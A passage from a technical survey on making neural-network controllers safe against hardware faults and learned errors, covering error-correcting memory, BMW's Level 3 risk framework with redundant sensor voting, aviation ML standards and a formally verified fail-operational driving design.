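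Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning made little difference, and that training on altered images made the network more sensitive to faults. Five runs with such a wide spread are too few to show whether moderate pruning helps. The second finding is more plausible because, as they note, earlier researchers had found the same in another type of network. It would mean that a standard way to protect a network from misleading inputs can make it more vulnerable to failing hardware.

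The spread may be the most important result. The same number of faults left some networks almost intact and ruined others, depending on which weights failed. A proof has to cover the worst case, which an average over random faults does not show. However, losing 40% of all weights is a far more extreme fault than one altered weight, and no verifier can handle it yet.

A single weight sticking at zero is also a mild fault. This changes a stored value of 5 by 5 steps, while flipping its first bit changes it by 128. A network that tolerates many missing weights may therefore fail after one flip.

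### Memory that repairs itself

Error-correcting memory is designed to restore the original weights, so that the network never runs with altered ones. It stores check bits, each of which records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap so that each single-bit flip makes a different combination of checks fail, which identifies the flipped bit.

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh describe two such codes for neural networks. One uses 7 check bits in every block of 64 and corrects one flip per block. The other uses 14 and corrects two. To avoid using extra memory, both store the check bits inside the weights, in the leading bits after the sign. These bits carry little information because most weights are small. When a weight is too large for this, the second code overwrites its last two bits instead. A proof should then be about the network with these slightly changed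 weights.

Unlike range checks, this method can be combined with a proof about the original network. If no block has more flips than the code can correct, the computer runs exactly the network that the engineers verified, whatever the network's size or number format. For example, a network with 10,000 8-bit weights fills 1,250 blocks. If each bit flips independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, there will be eight flips on average, and the chance that none occurs is only about 0.03%. With a code that corrects one flip per block, the chance of recovering every weight is about 97.5%.

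The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that bits flip independently, because one disturbance can flip several neighbouring bits. Geissler and colleagues note that error-correcting memory typically can't repair several flips at once, and that manufacturers often protect only selected parts of the memory because error correction takes extra space and computation. Error-correcting memory also doesn't protect calculations in the processor.

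*SANAI* (2026) reports much higher tolerance for an image classifier whose check bits are also stored inside the weights. Its accuracy was still 95.0% when 6% of the bits in the protected layers flipped. These layers hold about a quarter of the weights, including the 1% where errors can do the most damage. However, the test assumes that no flips occur in the memory that holds the check bits, and in a real memory the same disturbance could flip those bits too. The 95.0% is also a measured rate for random flips, not the worst ones.

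Fuengfusin and Tamukoh propose a method that uses no check bits. They multiply each layer's weights by a constant before storing them, so that the weights fill the available range, and divide by the same constant after reading them. If the constant is 4, a flip that changes the stored number by 1 changes the weight by 0.25. They tested this on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 8-bit weights and a flip probability of 1 in 10,000 per bit. Without flips, its accuracy was 72.3%. With flips, its average accuracy over ten runs was 68.8% when the weights filled the range and 14.4% when they filled about half of it.

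This doesn't restore the original network, so a proof about that network no longer applies. It also doesn't make every flip harmless. The 8-bit networks that Zhang and colleagues checked already use the full range in the same way, and most of the ACAS Xu properties still failed after a change to one weight.

### Fault tolerance also preserves mistakes

Error-correcting memory returns the weights the engineers stored, even if those weights are bad. In the first example, the network that had learned to brake only 20 m from the obstacle would still do so even if the memory repaired every flipped bit.

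Many measurements of fault tolerance leave out learned errors by design. Geissler and colleagues count only images that the intact network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom the network always misses never appears in their failure rate. In DeepDyve, the small network might disagree with the main one when the main one makes a learned error. The system then repeats the main calculation and accepts the result, which will be the same error.

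A proof that covers every allowed flip can detect learned errors, but only if its requirement describes safe behaviour. Suppose the requirement is that the car brakes fully at any distance up to 27 m. The late-braking network violates this even without a flip, so the proof fails. If the requirement is only that flips never change the network's command, the same network could pass. The digit checks by Zhang and colleagues use this second kind of requirement, since they test whether the network keeps its original answer. The collisions that Bak and Tran found in the ACAS Xu prototype also happened with every weight intact, so protecting the memory would not have prevented them.

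## Automated driving in production: joining the logic argument and the fault argument

A manufacturer that wants to sell a self-driving car has to deal with learned errors, corrupted memory, worn brakes and sensors that misread, all at once. BMW did this for the Personal Pilot L3, its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3 the driver may look away from the road but has to take over on request. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method BMW used to develop the system and get it approved. Werling works for BMW, so this is partly the maker's own account. The researchers warn that they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity rather than realism.

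### Which standard covers a learned error

Three standards for road vehicles bear on such a system.

| Standard | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety | 2018 | Hazards from malfunctions, meaning hardware faults and software faults |
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | 2022 | Hazards without a malfunction, from the limits of perception and decision-making or from a poor specification |
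| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and artificial intelligence | 2024 | Adapts the other two to machine learning |

Engineers who apply ISO 26262 start from a specification they assume is safe and look for departures from it. If the specification doesn't mention potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction. The standard also calls for fixing every error they find, which doesn't work for perception. Suppose a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 m and locate each one to within 1 m. Werling and colleagues write that no current system can do this every time, however much its makers improve it.

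If a network misses a pedestrian while every component works, the error falls under ISO 21448, which treats such "functional insufficiencies" separately from faults. Werling and colleagues find this division misleading. They say that nobody intends a car to miss pedestrians, and that other industries count a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety. They avoid both terms and call a learned error a performance insufficiency.

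The division causes less trouble when a driver is watching the road. In a lane-keeping system, a simple limit on the steering force prevents violent swerves, whatever causes them, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. At Level 3 the driver may not be looking, so the car's perception has to be reliable enough to prevent both.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't remove the difficulty. Its users need to know what error rate each AI component may have, so someone must already have derived these rates from the acceptable risk for the whole car. Much of BMW's framework is about how to do that.

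### Learned errors in aviation

The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. The slides they presented to the FAA, the US aviation regulator (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), treat an installed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and the sensors, memory and graphics processors around it as hardware that fails at random. A learned error would seem to make the model incorrect, but the slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. In practice this may come close to BMW's approach, which accepts some errors if they are rare enough.

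The standard is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and do not change afterwards. It will go no higher than assurance level C, on a scale from A, for the most critical functions, to E. A later issue would have to cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, like those of the racing car.

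Regulators are similarly cautious. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the European regulator, EASA, will at first accept no machine learning at levels A and B. The FAA has agreed on a way to certify a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. The network performs a level D function, suggesting cruising altitudes that pilots can ignore. The paper also explains that testers normally check whether their tests have run every part of the code, but that this check doesn't work for neural networks because a single input exercises every unit. EASA is exploring formal methods for analysing networks as one form of acceptable evidence.

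### A failure budget for each hazard

BMW's analysis begins with what the car might do wrong and ignores the cause. A software bug, a flipped bit or a misclassified object can each make the car brake for no reason, and the danger to the people inside is the same. For a hazard that arises in short-lived situations, Werling and colleagues calculate

injuries per hour = λ · p_b · p_c · p_i,

where λ is how often the situation arises per hour. The other factors are the probability p_b that the car then behaves dangerously, the probability p_c that this leads to a collision, and the probability p_i that the collision causes an injury of a given severity.

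In the main example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once every 50 hours. If the automated car doesn't react, it always hits the stopped vehicle, and one collision in ten is fatal. Without a reaction, there would be 0.02 · 1 · 1 · 0.1 = 0.002 fatal crashes per hour. If this hazard is allowed to cause one fatal crash per billion hours, the automated car may fail to react in at most one of every two million encounters.

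Each budget is a share of an overall target. The target requires the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do at every level of severity, with a safety margin. It excludes crashes that other road users cause and the car can't prevent.

Some hazards need no safety function. The team estimates that a tree falling directly in front of the car would cause about six severe injuries per ten billion hours, and accepts the risk. Engineers can avoid other hazards by changing the product. In one example, automatic lane changes would require a failure rate that seems unachievable with the planned sensors, so the engineers drop the feature.

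### Two votes out of three

BMW could not demonstrate a failure probability of one in two million by testing, because that would take about two million staged encounters without a failure. The usual alternative is redundancy, in which several components do the same job.

Suppose three independent channels each fail with probability p = 10⁻⁴ in an hour, and a voter does whatever at least two of them request. The system fails if two or three channels fail:

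3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸.

This is about 3,300 times less likely than the failure of a single channel. Voting also limits needless braking, which is dangerous in traffic. The table assumes that each channel has a 10⁻⁴ probability of missing an obstacle and the same probability of reporting one that isn't there.

| The car brakes if | Missed obstacle | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
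| any channel requests it | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| at least two channels request it | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| all three channels request it | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² |

If the three channels are copies of one wrongly trained network, such as the one that starts braking only 20 m from the obstacle, all three receive the same distance and compute the same command. At 27 m, where the car needs to brake, none of them commands braking. The voter detects no disagreement, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, just as it would with one copy.

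The copies still protect against a flipped bit in one of them, because the other two outvote it. But if the car has a 10⁻⁴ probability per hour of meeting a situation that the network gets wrong, the system fails with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ per hour, however many copies vote. The figure of 3 × 10⁻⁸ applies only to faults that occur independently in each copy.

### Channels that differ

An obvious response is to use channels that are unlikely to make the same mistake. BMW's example has three channels, which use a camera, radar and lidar respectively. Each has its own neural network, trained on separate data. A channel requests emergency braking when it detects an object in the lane closer than a safe distance, and the car brakes when at least two channels request it.

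To find out how often each channel fails, the engineers would stage 1,000 encounters on a test track. If a channel misses the obstacle k times in n encounters, they estimate its failure probability as

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

The added numbers prevent a channel with no observed failures from getting a probability of zero. In the example, the channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times, which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the voter fails with probability

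p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or roughly 100 times as many.

Even so, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is 22 times the budget of one in two million. If the channels were independent, about 2,450 encounters without a miss would be enough to meet it. Werling and colleagues also misprint the three estimates in a later example as 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, each a tenth of the correct value. With those values, the voter would appear to meet the budget easily.

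The saving in tests comes entirely from assuming independence, which 1,000 encounters can't confirm. Even if the voter failed 100 times as often as the formula predicts, there would be a one-in-three chance of seeing no joint failure in 1,000 encounters. A small overlap between failures also makes the voter much more likely to fail. If the three channels each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour, and 1% of each channel's failures affect all three at once, the voter's failure probability rises from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁶.

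In engineering, a common cause is anything that makes several components fail together, and Werling and colleagues give several examples. Radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background. Rain makes obstacles harder to detect and the road more slippery, so the car detects an obstacle later and needs more room to stop. A car that loses control of its steering on a slippery road may also be unable to carry out the emergency stop meant for that case. Using different types of sensor helps with some common causes. A wall that reflects laser rays away from two lidar scanners may still be visible to a camera.

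BMW's team estimates how well each channel performs in each type of situation and connects shared influences, such as speed or rain, in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of which quantities affect which, with a probability distribution for each. The diagram can represent only the influences that someone has identified. Neural networks trained on separate data may still make the same mistake, for example if a rare kind of vehicle is missing from every data set. None of the 83 papers that Zhang and Li reviewed focused on defence against common causes.

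### What the risk figure includes

Werling and colleagues next simulate many random encounters for each hazard. They draw the speed, the obstacle's position and the distance at which each channel detects it, then calculate the severity of any collision. This treats a late detection as a partial failure. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop. If the channels detect the obstacle at 40, 15 and 5 m, the voter receives its second request at 15 m. Ignoring delays, the car then hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s instead of 16.7 m/s.

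For the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. In the same example, human drivers cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such injuries per hour across all situations, so the risk from this one hazard was about seven times the whole allowance. Most of the risk must come from late detections, because outright failures of the voter are much rarer than the simulated injuries.

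The car's speed contributed most to the risk. The team rejected a lower speed limit because it would have made the system much less useful, and decided against faster reactions to sensor readings because they would have caused more needless braking. Data from cars on the road showed that vehicles usually stuck out into the lane because traffic in the next lane was jammed. The engineers therefore added a rule, missing from the original specification, that limits how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. No component had failed, and nobody retrained a network.

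When the simulated risks for all hazards add up to less than the target, the design passes. However, the simulation covers only performance limitations. Other causes of harm need different evidence:

| Cause | Evidence | Part of the simulated risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance limitations, including learned errors | Track experiments, fleet data, simulation | Yes |
| Random hardware faults | Development rules and, for the more critical functions, a calculation from the failure rates of parts | No |
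| Software faults | Development rules, such as code analysis and test coverage | No |
| Insufficient specification | Systematic search for hazards, expert review, simulation, monitoring of cars in use | Only for the hazards the team has found |

The rules get stricter as the hazard's integrity level under ISO 26262 rises from A to D. The partly blocked lane is rated B, and at that level the standard doesn't require calculating hardware failure rates. Software failure rates aren't calculated at any level, because no statistical method of measuring software reliability is widely accepted. Werling and colleagues rely on experience from past projects as evidence that the rules make bugs rare enough.

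The probability of harm is at most the sum of three terms:

P(harm without a fault) + P(harmful hardware fault) + P(harmful software fault).

The simulation estimates the first term, the hardware analysis can supply the second, and nobody has a number for the third. Engineers using the framework consider all causes together when they look for hazards and design the car, but its risk figure measures only nominal safety. That figure describes the whole car's risk only if the other two terms are small.

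Monitoring continues after the sale. If safety stops cluster on one stretch of road, for example, BMW can switch the system off there. Werling and colleagues write that the cars in use are performing as expected, but they publish no data on this.

### Using the same redundancy twice

The three channels protect against both learned errors and faults, but engineers can't claim full credit for both under ISO 26262. The standard allows them to develop redundant channels to a lower integrity level if the channels are sufficiently independent and each meets the safety requirement by itself. No perception channel meets the requirement alone, because each misses some obstacles. Werling and colleagues therefore keep every channel at the original level and describe this as a limitation of the standard.

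Suppose a fault stops one of the three channels, which each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ per hour, from sending requests. The voter still needs two requests, so both remaining channels must detect the obstacle. The probability of failure rises from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice that of a single channel. A car in this condition should therefore not keep driving for long. BMW's example assumes that the car monitors its components and, after a failure, either asks the driver to take over or stops.

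### The role of formal verification

Werling and colleagues report no formal verification of any network. Their example uses networks only to perceive the surroundings and a formula to determine when to brake. For a stationary obstacle, this formula is Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formula without the acceleration terms, plus a margin for control errors.

Because the distance checks and the voter are simple, the team assumes that they work exactly as specified. A theorem prover could check this part of the control logic, much as KeYmaera X checked the rules for the highway car. But the proof would have to assume the uncertain part, that two channels detect the obstacle in time.

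A proof about the perception networks would be much harder, partly because they are large and partly because nobody has a formula that defines which camera images contain a pedestrian. Even a verifier that could handle the requirement would just return a counterexample, since every perception network makes some mistakes. BMW already knows that such cases exist and needs to know how often they occur.

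A safety argument could still combine measurements with proofs. For the simulated racing car, Geng and colleagues measured limits on the estimation error and then proved the loop safe within those limits. A similar proof for BMW's braking rule could take measured detection distances as its assumptions. This would separate the part of the safety claim that is proved from the part that depends on test data.

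### Independent safety monitors

Another way to address the problem of identical copies is to have a simple program check the commands of a complicated one. The monitor that kept the highway car from crashing when the vehicle ahead braked worked this way.

BMW's production car has a similar structure. A main channel combines data from all the sensors and is designed for a comfortable ride, while separate checks each use one type of sensor. If two or more checks find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path. The main channel can therefore contain learned errors without causing a crash, as long as the checks catch them.

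However, a monitor depends on accurate obstacle positions. Suppose an obstacle is 20 m away, but a perception network places it at 40 m. If the driving network and the monitor both use this estimate, a monitor that brakes for obstacles within 27 m will approve the command to keep going. Giving the monitor its own sensor and perception network makes this less likely, but the two perception systems might still fail together. The monitor also enforces only the rules that someone has written, so it would not slow the car down for potholes if nobody had written a rule for them.

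### What the car does after a fault

A car at motorway speed can't simply switch itself off when a component fails. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that engineers use the terms for what should happen instead inconsistently, and proposed these definitions:

- A fail-operational system keeps working with its full normal performance.
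- A fail-degraded system keeps working safely, but with reduced performance.
- A fail-safe system stops doing its job and moves to a defined condition without unreasonable risk.
- A fail-unsafe system can't stay safe.

The label depends on the fault and on which part of the car it describes. In their example, two electric motors steer a car's wheels, and a faulty motor switches itself off, which makes that motor fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the force that normal steering requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If both motors fail while the car is moving, the steering would presumably be fail-unsafe.

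Stolte and colleagues assume that the specification is sufficient and fully accounts for the system's technical limits. A steering system could therefore be fail-operational for every listed fault and still correctly carry out a bad command from a neural network.

### A proof that the car changes modes correctly

In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), Fu, Groote and colleagues at the chip maker NXP and Eindhoven University of Technology applied formal verification to the part of the car that handles faults. The Boeing 777's flight controls have three complete channels, which the researchers consider too expensive for cars. Their design has a main driving channel, a simpler safety channel with fewer sensors, and an emergency channel that only brakes. Monitors check the sensors, software, processors and networks, as well as each other.

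The car has five modes:

| Mode | When the car uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No fault | Drives normally |
| Detour | Fault in the safety channel | Drives to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort stop | Fault in the main channel, or conditions it can't handle | Pulls over gently with the safety channel |
| Safe stop | The main processor's monitor or the main data network fails | Pulls over quickly, or stops in the lane if necessary |
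| Emergency stop | A further fault after a detour or comfort stop has begun | Brakes at once without using sensors |

In the definitions of Stolte and colleagues, a car that pulls over and stops is fail-safe rather than fail-operational, despite the paper's title.

The design can handle some sequences of three faults. For example, a sensor fails, and then the program that monitors it fails before reporting the problem. A second monitor detects this, shuts down the affected software and alerts a separate safety controller, which starts a comfort stop. If that controller also fails before the car has stopped, the second monitor starts an emergency stop.

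Fu and colleagues modelled every component as a state machine, which moves between a few states when certain events occur. They used the program mCRL2 to check five requirements in every state the combined model can reach. The system must never get stuck, and exactly one component without a fault must be in control at all times. The other three concern the changes from nominal driving, detour and comfort stop to the appropriate fallback. All five hold in the final model, which has over a billion states. The check took several days on a powerful server.

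The check also found an error that testing could easily have missed. An earlier version met every requirement when its data network could hold one or two waiting messages, but got stuck when the network could hold three. Messages about a faulty safety sensor had filled the network, so the command to start a detour could not get through. Finding the error took more than ten days of computing. The researchers fixed it by letting the blocked controller receive messages while it waited to send its own.

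The proof relies on the strong assumptions that every fault is permanent, that the monitors detect every fault, and that the power supply, the safety channel's data network and the changes between modes never fail. The model includes only combinations of faults for which a fallback remains. It also counts the car as safe as soon as a safe stop or an emergency stop begins, although braking blindly on a motorway could cause a crash.

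The model represents each part of the driving software as a state machine with six states, and it contains no road, speed or obstacle. The requirement that a component without a fault is in control doesn't guarantee that this component gives the right commands. If the car used the late-braking network and every component worked, the model would stay in nominal mode while the real car drove into the obstacle.

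Fu and colleagues plan for some wrong decisions. Their design compares the main channel with the safety channel to catch errors such as a planned path that leads to a collision. Whether the comparison would catch a learned error depends on how different the two channels are, but the proof assumes that detection always works.
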